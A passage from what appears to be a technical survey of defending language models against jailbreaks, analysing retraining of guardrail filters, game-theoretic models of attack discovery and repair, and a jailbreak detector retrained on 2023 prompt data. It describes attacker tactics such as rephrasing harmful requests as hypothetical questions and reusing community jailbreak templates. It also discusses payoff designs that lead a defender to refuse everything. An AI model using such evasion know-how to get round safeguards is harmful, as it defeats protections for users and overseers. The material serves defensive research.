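Zhu and Han use Banach's fixed-point theorem to prove convergence, as Perdomo and colleagues do, but with K in place of εβ/γ. K is the largest factor by which refitting can multiply the distance between two filters. If K is below 1, there is exactly one stable filter and retraining converges to it.

According to Zhu and Han, K is small when deploying a different filter hardly changes the share of prompts that meet the constraint, and when the constraint leaves some slack. Their argument that a finite K exists is incomplete. It bounds the difference between the two new filters' objectives by a multiple of the distance between the old filters. With a strongly convex objective, this bounds only the square of the distance between the new filters. If two old filters were 0.01 apart, the bound could allow new ones about 0.1 apart, so it can't establish contraction.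 The convergence theorem still holds because it assumes that K is below 1, but a defender would have to find K some other way.

### Why a stable filter is a Nash equilibrium

The theorems so far take D(w) as given. Zhu and Han connect it to a game by introducing attackers who choose an action a, which produces a distribution of prompts v(a). D(w) is then v(a) when a is the attackers' best response to w.

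Suppose that w* and a* form a Nash equilibrium. The attackers are best-responding, so v(a*) equals D(w*). The defender is also best-responding, so w* is the lightest filter that meets the constraint on v(a*), and therefore on D(w*), which makes w* stable by definition. The argument also works in reverse, as it does for any stable classifier, but it requires the attackers to have only one best response. If they have two, a filter may be stable against one and not the other.

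In Zhu and Han's main example, such attackers are rewarded for prompts that work and penalised for departing from a baseline distribution. Their best response makes high-reward prompts more common and others rarer, as DuoGuard's generator does. These attackers never write a prompt that had zero probability in the baseline, so they cannot invent a technique.

### The sign of the attacker's formula

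For the guardrail, Zhu and Han use a more concrete attacker, who starts from an openly malicious prompt ξ₀ and rewrites it. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, the attacker chooses ξ to maximise

y(w·ξ) − c(‖ξ − ξ₀‖)

where c is the cost of moving away from the original meaning. The text describes attackers who rewrite requests as hypothetical or academic questions to get past the filter. The formula describes the opposite. A malicious prompt has y = −1, so the attacker who maximises y(w·ξ) makes the score as negative as possible, and negative scores are the ones that the filter blocks.

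The error carries through the derivation. The printed best response is

ξ = ξ₀ + yα(‖w‖)w

where α is a positive number that depends on the size of the weights. Multiplying by yw, and using y² = 1, gives the new margin:

y(w·ξ) = y(w·ξ₀) + α(‖w‖)‖w‖²

Every rewrite therefore raises the filter's margin and makes the defender's constraint easier to meet. For example, suppose there is one feature, α = 1/(1 + w), and an attack starts at +0.2, on the allowed side. Against a filter of weight 3, the attacker moves it down by 0.75, to −0.55, where the filter blocks it with a margin of 1.65.

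An attacker who wants to evade the filter maximises −y(w·ξ) minus the cost. The best response is then ξ = ξ₀ − yα(‖w‖)w, and the margin falls by α(‖w‖)‖w‖² instead of rising. The printed sign would suit harmless users who rephrase their prompts to avoid a refusal, since they have y = +1 and also want a positive score. The sign affects everything the paper derives about the guardrail, but not the general theorems on existence, convergence and Nash equilibrium, which do not use the best-response formula.

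A smaller error is that the text describes α as increasing, although its example, 1/(λ + κ‖w‖), decreases as ‖w‖ grows. The distance the attacker moves, ‖w‖/(λ + κ‖w‖), does increase and levels off at 1/κ, which fits the accompanying explanation that further rewriting brings diminishing returns.

### Both signs in one dimension

A filter with a single weight is enough to compare the two signs. Let attacks start at −m, a distance m inside the blocked region, and let ordinary prompts stay at +3. With λ = κ = 1, attackers move by w/(1 + w), which is always less than 1. Set q to 0, so that every prompt needs a margin of at least 1. The lightest filter that achieves this has a weight of 1 divided by the distance of the nearest prompt from the boundary. In the cases below, that prompt is always an attack, so the retraining rules are

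- printed sign: w(next) = 1/(m + w/(1 + w))
- evasion: w(next) = 1/(m − w/(1 + w)), as long as attacks stay in the blocked region

With m = 2 and attackers who never react, the best weight is 0.5. Retraining from there under the printed sign, which makes the attackers cooperate, produces weights of 0.429, 0.435 and 0.434, where it settles. The final weight is below 0.5 because the attacks have moved away from the boundary. Under evasion, where the attackers resist, the weights are 0.6, 0.615 and 0.618, so the final weight is above 0.5. Retraining converges quickly in both cases.

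For attacks that start closer to the boundary, the sign determines whether retraining converges. The table gives the outcome of retraining from a weight of 0.5.

| Starting distance m | Best weight if nobody reacts | Printed sign | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | settles at 0.434 | settles at 0.618 |
| 1 | 1 | settles at 0.707 | grows by 1 every round |
| 0.5 | 2 | settles at 1 | attacks cross over after the first round |

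With m = 1, the evasion rule simplifies to w(next) = 1 + w. Each refit gives the current attacks a margin of exactly 1, but attackers then move closer to the boundary, which reduces the margin to w/(1 + w). No weight achieves a margin of 1 on the attacks made in response to it, so there is no stable filter. If the defender caps the weight, the refit at the cap has no solution, which violates the existence theorem's assumption that some permitted filter always meets the constraint.

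With m = 0.5, the first refit raises the weight from 0.5 to 6. Attackers respond by moving 0.857, from −0.5 to +0.357, which is on the allowed side. Blocking them would now require a negative weight, which would also block the ordinary prompts at +3, so no filter of this kind can separate the two groups.

In the range where retraining works, K is the largest slope of the evasion rule, which is 1/m² and occurs at w = 0. K is therefore 0.25 for m = 2 and reaches 1 at m = 1, where the stable filter disappears. A leader who anticipated the attackers would do no better in this example. For m = 2, the lightest weight that meets the constraint on the data it induces is 0.618, the same as the stable weight, and for m = 1 or less no weight meets the constraint.

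The model might perform worse than a real filter because its formula has no adjustable cut-off, so the boundary always passes through zero. If the defender could also refit a cut-off, retraining for m = 0.5 would settle at a weight of 0.643 and a cut-off of 1.45, because attackers who can move by less than 1 never get near the ordinary prompts at 3. No cut-off would help if attackers could move as far as the ordinary prompts.

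Attackers in the model also react to the size of the weights, which they may be unable to observe. Doubling every weight doubles the scores but leaves every verdict unchanged. In the case with m = 1, the filters with weights 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 all block the same prompts, and none of the attacks gets through. An attacker who sees only refusals would respond to where the boundary is and have no reason to try harder against a filter with larger weights.

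### Growing samples

A defender cannot see the whole distribution D(w), only a sample of N prompts. Zhu and Han therefore use the scenario approach, a standard technique in which every sampled prompt has to meet the constraint. If each prompt's constraint is convex and the best filter is unique, the fitted filter fails on at most a share q of the full distribution with probability at least 1 − β, provided that N is large enough. Geng and Xie give a simple sufficient number:

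N = (2/q)(ln(1/β) + d)

where d is the number of weights. For an embedding of 768 numbers, a common size, with q = 1% and β = one in a million, this is about 156,000 labelled prompts per round.

To make the random errors shrink to zero, Zhu and Han increase the sample size N with the round number t, in proportion to d + ln t. They prove that retraining then converges to the stable filter with probability 1, if K is below 1 and the fitted filter approaches the exact one as N grows. They give the fitted filter's error as proportional to √(d/N). Under their schedule, halving the error from its first-round value requires ln t to reach 3d, which takes about ten trillion rounds with only ten weights. In practice, a defender would have to start with a sample large enough to make the error acceptable from the first round.

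The assumption that the fitted filter approaches the exact one has a more basic problem. The fitted filter must succeed on every prompt in the sample, while the exact filter may fail on a share q of prompts. Geng and Xie point out that with a very large sample, the solution's failure rate goes to zero and it becomes far more cautious than the tolerance requires. *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case* (Assif P. K., Chatterjee and Banavar, 2019) describes a result by Ramponi for the closely related problem of minimising the worst loss in a sample. For convex problems on a closed and bounded set, the sampled answer converges to the true worst-case answer as the sample grows. A larger sample therefore brings the defender closer to a filter with no tolerance for failure, which generally differs from the exact filter.

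The difference can determine whether retraining settles. In the one-dimensional example under evasion, let 2% of traffic be attacks with m = 1 and another 10% be attacks with m = 2, and set q to 5%. The exact rule is allowed to ignore the 2%, so the weight settles at 0.618. A sample of 200 prompts contains at least one of the m = 1 attacks 98% of the time, and whenever it does, the refitted weight is 1 + w. The weight therefore rises in every round except those whose sample misses these attacks, and larger samples make such rounds rarer.

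A defender could avoid this by allowing a fixed share of the sampled prompts to fail. Geng and Xie also describe this method, but choosing which prompts may fail turns an easy optimisation into a mixed-integer problem that is much harder to solve at scale.

### The simulation

Zhu and Han illustrate the method with a simulation in which attackers mutate their prompts in response to a guardrail, which is a linear support vector machine on text embeddings. One figure shows the guardrail's boundary and the prompts over several rounds, with the malicious cluster moving up and to the right after the first guardrail is deployed. Another figure shows the guardrail's weights approaching a fixed point, next to a curve of the growing sample size. Zhu and Han chose the sample-size schedule, so that curve is not a result.

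The weights stop moving, as the theory predicts when K is below 1. But Zhu and Han do not report K, so the run does not test that condition. Convergence also does not show whether the attackers were evading the filter, because in one dimension with m = 2, retraining settles under either sign. The direction the cluster moved on the plot would help only if we also knew which side of the boundary it moved toward, which their description omits.

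*SoK* judges guardrails by how well they stop attacks, how efficiently they run and how many harmless queries they block. Zhu and Han report neither an attack success rate nor a false refusal rate, and they do not give the size of the embedding, which determines how many prompts the sampling theorem requires. Their simulation involved no human attackers and illustrates only that retraining can settle against one programmed response. It provides no evidence about how much protection the settled filter would give, so the filter cannot be compared numerically with the guardrails in earlier sections.

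### Attackers who change over time

Zhu and Han call the method model-free because the defender never needs to know what attackers want or what they give up by disguising their prompts. In the example, retraining reaches 0.618 from the prompts alone, without the formula w/(1 + w). This is an advantage over approaches that begin with a model of the attacker, such as the game tree that Han and Zhu (2025) use in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* to anticipate an attacker's next moves. But this advantage holds only if the prompts come from real attackers. Zhu and Han propose to collect them through simulated interactions with a language model, and whoever writes the simulation has to decide how the attackers behave. With real attackers, the defender has to face another round of attacks for every round of retraining.

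Like the original theory, the method needs the response map D(w) to stay the same over time. Zhu and Han write that the framework remains "robust to unknown, heterogeneous, and dynamically changing behaviors", but their theorems cover unknown and varied behavior only if the overall response is fixed.

Wood, Bianchin and Dall'Anese (2021), in *Online Projected Gradient Descent for Stochastic Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, worked out how closely a defender who takes small gradient steps can follow a stable point that moves. They tested the method on simulated charging of electric vehicles. When each step shrinks the distance to the current stable point by at least a factor r, and the point then moves by at most φ, the distance eventually stays below about

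φ/(1 − r)

If the map is fixed, φ is zero and the method converges. The same reasoning applies to full retraining, with K in place of r. So a guardrail can stay close to a moving target if attackers' methods change slowly and K is well below 1.

For the evading attackers in one dimension, both conditions can fail together. Suppose attackers find phrasings of harmful requests that start closer to ordinary prompts, so that m falls. The stable weight is 0.618 at m = 2, 1 at m = 1.5 and 2.70 at m = 1.1, while K rises from 0.25 to 0.44 and then 0.83. Each further improvement by the attackers moves the stable filter by more, and retraining takes longer to reach it. At m = 1, no stable filter exists.

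## Jailbreak defence modelled as a Stackelberg game

Repeated retraining requires finding the attacks that get through and using them to improve the guardrail. Both steps cost money, which the models of retraining ignore. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) treat this spending as the defender's move. The defender first pays for how fast it can find flaws and how fast it can repair them. The attackers observe both speeds and then choose how hard to search for flaws. This model represents the guardrail as a set of flaws that one side or the other will find first, whereas in the spam-filter game with the defender as leader, the defender chose the filter's weights.

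### A race to find the same flaw

Take a single flaw that neither side has found yet.

- m is the rate at which the defender's testing finds it, so the average wait is 1/m.
- μ, which is now a rate, measures how fast the defender repairs the flaw once attackers are using it. They can use it for 1/μ on average.
- a is the attackers' search effort, which finds the flaw at the rate ra.
- v is the attackers' benefit per unit of time that the flaw stays usable.
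- c is their cost per unit of effort, which they pay in advance.

If the defender finds the flaw first, the attackers get nothing. They win the race with probability ra/(ra + m), so their expected payoff is

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

Setting its slope in a to zero gives vrm/(μ(ra + m)²) = c. Write θ, which now stands for a threshold instead of a classifier, for vr/c, the attackers' benefit times their search productivity divided by their search cost. The attackers' best response is then

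ra = √(θm/μ) − m

or no search at all if the right-hand side is negative. It is zero or negative exactly when

mμ ≥ θ

This is the condition for deterrence. When it fails, the probability of a compromise is 1 − √(mμ/θ).

With θ = 100, m = 4 and μ = 9, the product mμ is 36, so attackers search and a compromise has probability 0.4. With m = μ = 10, the product is 100 and attackers no longer gain from searching. Deterrence depends only on the product, so a defender who finds flaws slowly (m = 4) can still deter attackers by repairing them fast enough (μ = 25).

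The number of attacks is a poor guide to whether the defence is improving. With μ = 9, raising m from 1 to 2.8 increases the attackers' search rate ra from 2.3 to 2.8, because they have to hurry to win the race. The probability of a compromise still falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, had already found a similar rise and fall in a simpler Stackelberg game. In their model, each attempt to break in costs c and succeeds with probability s, and the first success brings a gain of G. Attackers stay away only if s is at most 1 − e^(−c/G). If the gain is ten times the cost of an attempt, the defence can let through up to 9.5% of attempts and still deter attackers. If it is a thousand times the cost, the limit is 0.1%. A jailbreak attempt may cost no more than one prompt, so an attacker with a serious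 purpose is probably closer to the second case.

Majumdar and Chavan add repair after a compromise, but repair deters attackers only if their benefit grows with the time they can use the flaw. That condition is reasonable for an attacker who sells access to a jailbroken model, but one who wants a single dangerous answer gets the whole benefit at once. If that benefit is a fixed amount B, the payoff becomes B × ra/(ra + m) − ca, and deterring the attacker requires m ≥ Br/c however fast the repairs are.

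### When deterrence costs more than it is worth

Let L be the defender's loss per unit of time that attackers can use the flaw, and κ the price of raising m by one unit. For a fixed μ, the expected loss is

(L/μ) × (1 − √(mμ/θ))

and one more unit of m reduces it by L/(2√(θmμ)). The saving shrinks as m grows. At the point of deterrence, where mμ = θ, it is L/(2θ), so a defender who can buy only discovery should pay for full deterrence if κ is no higher than that.

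Suppose L = 900, with θ = 100 and μ = 9 as before. Each compromise then causes an average loss of 100. The first extra unit of m above 4 saves about 7.5, and the last one before deterrence saves about 4.5. The defender should deter attackers completely if a unit costs less than 4.5 and buy nothing if it costs more than 7.5. The table shows the outcome at an intermediate price of 6.

| Discovery rate m | Probability of compromise | Spending | Expected loss | Total |
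|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (no extra spending) | 0.40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 6.25 (the leader's optimum) | 0.25 | 13.5 | 25 | 38.5 |
| 11.1 (full deterrence) | 0 | 42.7 | 0 | 42.7 |

Full deterrence is affordable here, but it costs more than doing nothing.

The condition κ ≤ L/(2θ) can be written as κ ≤ (L/v) × ½ × (c/r), where c/r is the attackers' cost per unit of their own discovery rate. So if a compromise harms the defender as much as it benefits the attackers, deterrence is worthwhile only if the defender can find flaws at no more than half the attackers' cost. Deterrence can be worthwhile at a higher cost when the harm is much greater than the attackers' benefit, as it would be for help with weapons. Automated attacks that lower c make deterrence harder to justify.

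The defender may also buy faster repair, at a price of η per unit of μ. If discovery and repair have the same unit price and neither rate starts above 10, the cheapest way to deter attackers with θ = 100 is to raise both m and μ to 10. With the option to buy repair, deterrence is optimal if either price is low enough. The limit for η is Lm₀²/(2θ²), where m₀ is the defender's initial discovery rate. This limit is only 0.72 in the example.

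Between these extremes, a defender may invest in both discovery and repair and still accept attacks. The probability of a compromise then depends on the price of discovery but not on the price of repair. With κ = 6, halving η from 6 to 3 leaves the probability at 0.25 but shortens the average compromise from 0.103 to 0.073 units of time, an improvement that incident counts alone would not show.

Majumdar and Chavan computed the equilibrium for 25,921 combinations of the two prices and simulated the race at five selected equilibria. The simulated results closely matched the formulas (for instance, a compromise probability of 0.498 where the theory gives 0.5). This checks the algebra, but a company cannot use the results to find θ for its own guardrail, because Majumdar and Chavan chose the parameters for illustration and did not fit them to attack data.

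### Why deterrence is not stable

Suppose discovery costs 4 per unit, so the defender's optimum as leader is full deterrence, at a total cost of 28.4. Once nobody is searching, the defender's best response is to cancel the extra testing, which saves the whole 28.4 until the attackers return. Costly deterrence is therefore never a Nash equilibrium in this model.

The counterpart of a performatively stable point is a level of spending that is already the best one for the attacks it provokes. Holding the attackers' search fixed, the defender minimises κm + (L/μ) × ra/(ra + m). Combining this with the attackers' best response gives

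m(stable) = θ/(μ(1 + κθ/L)²)

At κ = 4 the stable budget is 5.33, which gives a compromise probability of 0.31 and a total cost of 36.1 instead of 28.4. A defender who starts at the full-deterrence budget of 11.1 and keeps adjusting it to the current level of attack moves to 4, then to 5.50, 5.29 and 5.33. At κ = 6 the stable budget is exactly 4, so a defender who adjusts this way never buys the extra testing that a leader would.

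The gap between the two equilibria is much larger here than in the one-feature filter. An annual budget may also be easier to commit to than a set of classifier weights. A company that sets its testing budget once a year is the Stackelberg leader because attackers adjust within weeks, but it still has to resist cutting the budget after a quiet year.

### Repairing a finite list of attacks

The race concerns a single flaw, but a guardrail has many. Majumdar and Chavan also ask whether a defender who keeps finding and repairing them will ever finish. Suppose there is a fixed list of N possible attacks, and each round of testing finds each attack that still works with probability at least p. Before the next round, the defender blocks every attack found, and no fix is later lost.

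Any one attack is then still open after t rounds with probability at most (1 − p)ᵗ. The probability that at least one of them is open cannot exceed the sum of these probabilities:

P(any attack still open after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − p)ᵗ

This tends to zero, so the defender finishes with probability 1. For a 95% chance of finishing, ln(N/0.05)/p rounds are enough. With p = 0.01, that is 1,221 rounds for 10,000 attacks and 1,912 for ten million, because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of attacks.

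The task is harder than the logarithm suggests. If each open attack is found with probability 0.01, the first round involves finding and repairing about 100 attacks when 10,000 are open, and about 100,000 when ten million are open.

If testing draws one attack at random per round, the wait is much longer. When k of the N attacks are still open, a draw finds one of them with probability k/N, so the next repair takes N/k rounds on average. Adding these waits gives

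N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For 1,000 attacks this comes to about 7,485 rounds. The first 900 repairs take about 2,300 of them, and the last 100 take the rest.

Repairs that generalise greatly reduce the number of rounds needed. If the 1,000 attacks fall into ten equal families, and finding any member leads to a repair for the whole family, the same sum with N = 10 gives about 29 rounds. The families must also be easy to find. If one family contained only one of the 1,000 attacks, finding it would take 1,000 rounds on average.

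Companies sometimes design a fix for a whole family of jailbreaks. CyberScoop reports that after government researchers found a new universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its entire safeguard architecture instead of patching that one technique.

The theorem sets no condition on harmless requests, so a guardrail that blocks everything satisfies it. To address this, Majumdar and Chavan separately propose checking every update against two growing lists, one of attacks it must block and one of harmless prompts it must allow. They also built a prototype that checks such requirements in the proof language Lean. A defender who follows this rule may eventually have no available classifier that passes both lists, as happened with the linear filter once its attackers had crossed to the allowed side.

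### Do repairs work, and do they last?

The theorem still holds if repairs only sometimes work. If each repair succeeds with probability at least s, whatever happened before, and failed repairs do no damage, then ps replaces p. Software patches give an idea of how often repairs fail to cover a whole family. *P2Patch* (2026) tested patches for software vulnerabilities by attacking the patched program again. In 41% of runs, the patch blocked the original attack, but another attack later got through by the same flaw. If family repairs for guardrails succeeded 59% of the time, the ten families above would take about 50 rounds instead of 29, provided a failed repair left the family as easy to find as before.

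Ming and colleagues report that the guardrail at Sangfor Technologies, after retraining on role-play jailbreaks, caught 97.7% of them in a test built mostly from production traffic. A company would consider that threat closed, but it is still open by the theorem's definition because 2.3% of the role-play jailbreaks get through. If each of an attacker's variants independently had that chance of getting through, the attacker would need about 30 variants for an even chance of at least one success.

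If repairs sometimes fail, the defender takes longer to close every attack, but if repaired attacks can reopen, the work never permanently ends. Suppose that each repaired attack reopens with probability 0.001 per round, while testing finds and repairs each open one with probability 0.01. The share of open attacks then approaches 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%. Of 10,000 attacks, about 909 would be open at any time, however long the defender continues. Even if only one repair in 100,000 were lost per round, about ten attacks would be open on average.

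The evidence on whether repairs last is mixed. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to compare three language models on matched attacks. Fable 5 was markedly more robust than Opus 4.8, but the next minor release, Fable 5.1, lost most of that improvement. The study compared models rather than separate guardrails, and a new model version changes much more than its defences.

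Repairs to Sangfor's guardrail lasted much better. In each round, the company retrains the guardrail from the original base model on all the data it has kept, instead of adjusting the previous version. On the first of six new threats, requests rewritten in classical Chinese, the guardrail's F-measure was 96.7 just after the repair and 96.2 five versions later. Scores on the other threats also stayed within about half a point of their initial values or rose slightly.

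The release rule would have allowed worse results, however. A new version may go live if its score on each earlier threat is no more than five points below the previous version's. Since each version is compared only with the one before it, small losses could add up over many rounds without breaking the rule.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar cycle with outside testers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together allowed an attack with a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse while the company strengthened them, with roughly weekly meetings. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports.

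By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and their attempts set off many warnings that would probably have got an ordinary user banned. In the race model, this raised the attackers' cost c and so lowered θ, which helps deter attackers without any change in m or μ. This result is weaker than the coverage theorem's guarantee, because universal jailbreaks reportedly became harder to find, but nothing in the account indicates that the testers ran out of them.

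### When new attacks keep arriving

A longer list of attacks delays the end of the process, but a list that keeps growing may prevent it from ending. The list can grow when a model accepts longer prompts, for instance, or gains access to tools. Majumdar and Chavan prove that every attack is eventually repaired for good if repairs work and last, and if testing keeps some minimum chance of finding each attack once it exists. This minimum may differ between attacks. Even under these conditions, there may never be a time when all attacks are repaired.

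Suppose that two new attacks appear each round and the defender repairs the oldest open one. The defender eventually repairs every attack, since attack number n is repaired in round n. But the number of open attacks grows by one each round without limit, so 5,000 are open after 5,000 rounds.

If testing keeps pace, the number of open attacks levels off instead. If five new attacks appear each round and testing finds each open one with probability 0.01, about 500 are open on average, which is more than enough for an attacker who needs only one.

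This is a third possible outcome, besides settling at a stable guardrail and cycling between old ones. The guardrail keeps changing but does not cycle, because no repaired attack works again. In the spam simulation, by contrast, old words became useful to spammers again each time the filter shifted to other words. A company in this position could truthfully report that it had fixed every jailbreak from last year and still be open to attack every day.

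A limit on prompt length makes the list finite, but still far too long to search. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so testing a million per round would leave nearly all of them with no realistic chance of discovery. The family is therefore a more useful unit than the individual prompt, and whether the third outcome occurs depends on whether people keep inventing new families.

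The defender eventually finds a given attack even if the chance of finding it falls over time, as long as the chances in successive rounds add up to infinity. If testing finds an attack with probability 1/t in round t, starting from round 2, the attack is still open after 1,000 rounds with probability 0.001. If the probability is 1/t² instead, there is a ½ chance that the defender never finds it. So testers who turn to newer techniques too quickly may never find some of the old ones. The theorem gives no guarantee for a family of attacks that no tester has thought of, because the chance of finding it is zero until somebody does.

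Majumdar and Chavan present these results as an answer to *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. They accept this conclusion for fixed guardrails but reply that real ones change. Each guardrail in a sequence can miss some attacks, even though every attack is eventually covered by a later guardrail.

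Vassilev's proof does not establish its conclusion even for fixed guardrails. The proof relies on the fact that no checker can verify that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than n. This concerns how compressible the prompt is, and a guardrail can block the prompt without knowing that. A guardrail that refuses everything is a simple counterexample, because it stops every adversarial prompt. A valid version of the theorem would have to require that the guardrail also let harmless prompts through. The results on growing lists do not depend on the theorem.

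### A conversation as a game tree

Majumdar and Chavan's defender chooses a budget before any attack begins. Han and Zhu apply the Stackelberg game to a much shorter period, a single conversation. The attacker opens with a prompt. The defender, here the language model itself, can accept, reject or redirect it, and the attacker chooses the next prompt after seeing the reply. This continues for a fixed number of rounds. Every possible conversation is a path through a tree, and each path ends with one of three labels.

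| Outcome | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | +1 | −1 |
| Safe interaction | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked | −1 | +1 |

Both players see the whole conversation, and the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. Han and Zhu solve the game by backward induction, starting with the last round and using its value to find the best actions in the round before, and so on back to the first. In the resulting equilibrium, the defender's action is optimal after every possible conversation, including those that neither player would choose.

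The order of moves in the formal definition causes a small problem. Each round after the opening prompt consists of the model's reply followed by the attacker's next prompt, so the conversation ends with an unanswered prompt, which cannot produce a harmful answer. The paper's example tree avoids this by having the model reply last.

The payoffs cause a larger problem. Blocking is worth +1 to the defender, a safe interaction is worth 0, and false refusals carry no penalty, so a defender who can always reject should reject everything, including harmless prompts. The game then ends in the first round with the defender's highest payoff. To avoid this, the model would need to classify the rejection of a harmless prompt as something other than "blocked".

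A small change to the game shows what such a penalty would do. Let π be the probability that the user is an attacker who would obtain a harmful answer, and let f be the penalty for refusing a harmless user. Accepting is worth −π on average and rejecting is worth π − f(1 − π), so the defender should accept when

f(1 − π) > 2π

If one user in a thousand is an attacker, accepting is better once f exceeds about 0.002, so a penalty of just one five-hundredth of the harm from a jailbreak reverses the advice to reject everybody. But the defender no longer knows whether a user is an attacker, so the game no longer has perfect information and simple backward induction does not solve it.

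In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) study a game in which the attacker moves first and the model answers. They prove that if a refusal or other safe reply is always available, the model's answer to every prompt is safe at equilibrium. This is because the model picks its best answer to each prompt, and that answer must be at least as good as a refusal, which counts as safe. Unlike Han and Zhu, they penalise the model in training for refusing harmless requests, so refusing everything is not its best policy.

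The theorem's guarantee assumes that the model finds the best answer to every prompt, which includes recognising every disguised request, the difficult part of jailbreak defence. In training, the guardrail Qwen3Guard classifies answers as safe or harmful, so any harmful answer that it misclassifies as safe earns the same reward as a safe one.

A company fixes its guardrail before a conversation starts, so it is the leader in the sense used in the spam-filter games, even though the guardrail judges each prompt after it is sent. Han and Zhu's defender commits to less, because backward induction lets it choose again in every round. In their game, committing to a complete plan in advance would not help the defender, because the payoffs are zero-sum and both sides see every move.

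### A defence that looks ahead

The full tree is far too large to solve, so Han and Zhu propose a defender that explores part of it. They call it the Purple Agent because it combines the roles of a red team, which attacks, and a blue team, which defends. It starts with a harmless prompt and grows a tree of variations, using a method from robotics that extends the tree towards randomly chosen points. If the model's answer to a new prompt is harmful, the agent adds a defence at that prompt, such as a filter or a redirection. If the answer is safe, the agent simulates how an attacker might continue for several more steps, and adds a defence if any continuation leads to a jailbreak.

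This procedure anticipates the attacker's next prompts within a conversation but, unlike a Stackelberg leader, does not work out how attackers will change their methods once the new defences are in place. In that respect it is closer to Majumdar and Chavan's cycle of discovery and repair, and the same conditions apply: the random search must keep some chance of reaching every attack, and each added defence must work and last.

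A defender that looks ahead needs a reliable way to recognise a harmful answer. But a defender that has one could use it directly as an output guardrail and block the answer when it appears, so looking ahead is useful mainly when harm builds up over several answers that each look acceptable.

The computation needed to look ahead grows quickly with the number of steps. With three continuations at each step and five steps, the agent has to check 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 prompts for every safe prompt in the tree. More checks also produce more false alarms. If the agent had an independent 1% chance of misjudging each answer in a harmless continuation as a jailbreak, it would add a defence to 97% of harmless openings. A real attacker could also continue almost any harmless conversation in a harmful direction, so blocking every prompt that might lead to harm would block nearly all prompts.

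The 2025 version of the paper describes the Purple Agent, with two diagrams, but reports no success rate. A test of the defence would have to measure false refusals as well as successful attacks, because the payoffs reward blocking and the search can flag harmless openings.

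## A jailbreak detector retrained on ten months of real conversations

Zhu and Han specified in advance how their attackers behave, as did Majumdar and Chavan. Piet and colleagues instead worked from dated records of prompts that people used or recommended to one another in 2023. They used these records to compare a detector trained once with detectors retrained regularly, mostly without new human labels.

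### Where the prompts came from

The dataset runs from late February to late December 2023 and contains 19,650 harmless prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot, while most of the jailbreaks are reconstructions.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site, which gave them 76 usable templates. They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. On average, half the draws imitated novices, who choose templates in proportion to their votes, and half imitated experienced users, who prefer the templates gaining votes fastest.

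Roughly 900 more come from JailbreakHub, a collection of posts from Discord, Reddit and similar sites. Its labels were too unreliable for training a detector, so Piet and colleagues relabelled the posts, first with keyword searches and then by reading the rest. They kept about a third of the 2,674 distinct posts that JailbreakHub had marked as jailbreaks. Many of the posts they dropped were role-play stories that work for only one request. Nearly all the templates they kept lacked a harmful question, so they added a different one to each.

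They also searched WildChat for hidden jailbreaks. They had a small language model, Mistral, answer every prompt, then read the 1,200 prompts whose answers a moderation tool had flagged and found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak that failed against Mistral may still be labeled "harmless".

Detection is probably easier on this dataset than in deployment. The 3,000 reconstructed jailbreaks reuse at most 76 templates, so a template that a detector learns one week will often appear again later. Attacks also make up about a sixth of the dataset's prompts, far more than in ordinary traffic.

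### Training once or every week

The detector is a language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify prompts. Piet and colleagues trained it on the first month of data, with human labels, and tested it on the other nine. They set its threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Without retraining, it missed 4.2% of jailbreaks. With weekly retraining on all the data so far, it missed 0.3%.

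The second figure was the same whether the detector was retrained on correct labels for every new prompt or on its own predictions, so it needed no human labels after the first month. If the prompts were spread evenly over the ten months, people had to label about 2,400 prompts in that first month.

This result depends on a good start. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed when the detector may flag 1% of harmless prompts.

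| Detector and schedule | Never retrained | Retrained on correct labels | Retrained on its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| One week of initial labels, every two months | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Smaller model, one month, weekly | 6.5% | 0.3% | 5.4% |
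| Only the output layer trained, one month, weekly | 3.6% | 0.1% | 4.4% |

Every version worked well with correct labels, but with its own labels the detector sometimes did worse than with no retraining. The researchers repeated only the comparison in the first row, so the smaller differences may be chance, but the last two columns differ greatly in every row below it. Selecting data to save computing time did not help either. The detector missed 2.2% when it retrained each week on only the half of the data it was least certain about.

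Self-labelling can also make retraining appear to have reached a stable point when it hasn't. If the detector passes every copy of a new jailbreak, those copies enter the training set labelled as harmless, and the next version learns to pass them too. Retraining may then leave the detector unchanged, but it is not performatively stable, because another detector would have a lower loss on the same data with correct labels.

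The share of attacks in the data also matters. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 20 of the 19,650 harmless prompts, which hardly affects a training set with 3,900 jailbreaks. If only one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the detector would flag 997 attacks and 999 harmless prompts out of a million, so about half the prompts labeled as jailbreaks in its training data would be harmless. A company with such traffic would need people to check at least the flagged prompts.

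### A detector that tests what a prompt does

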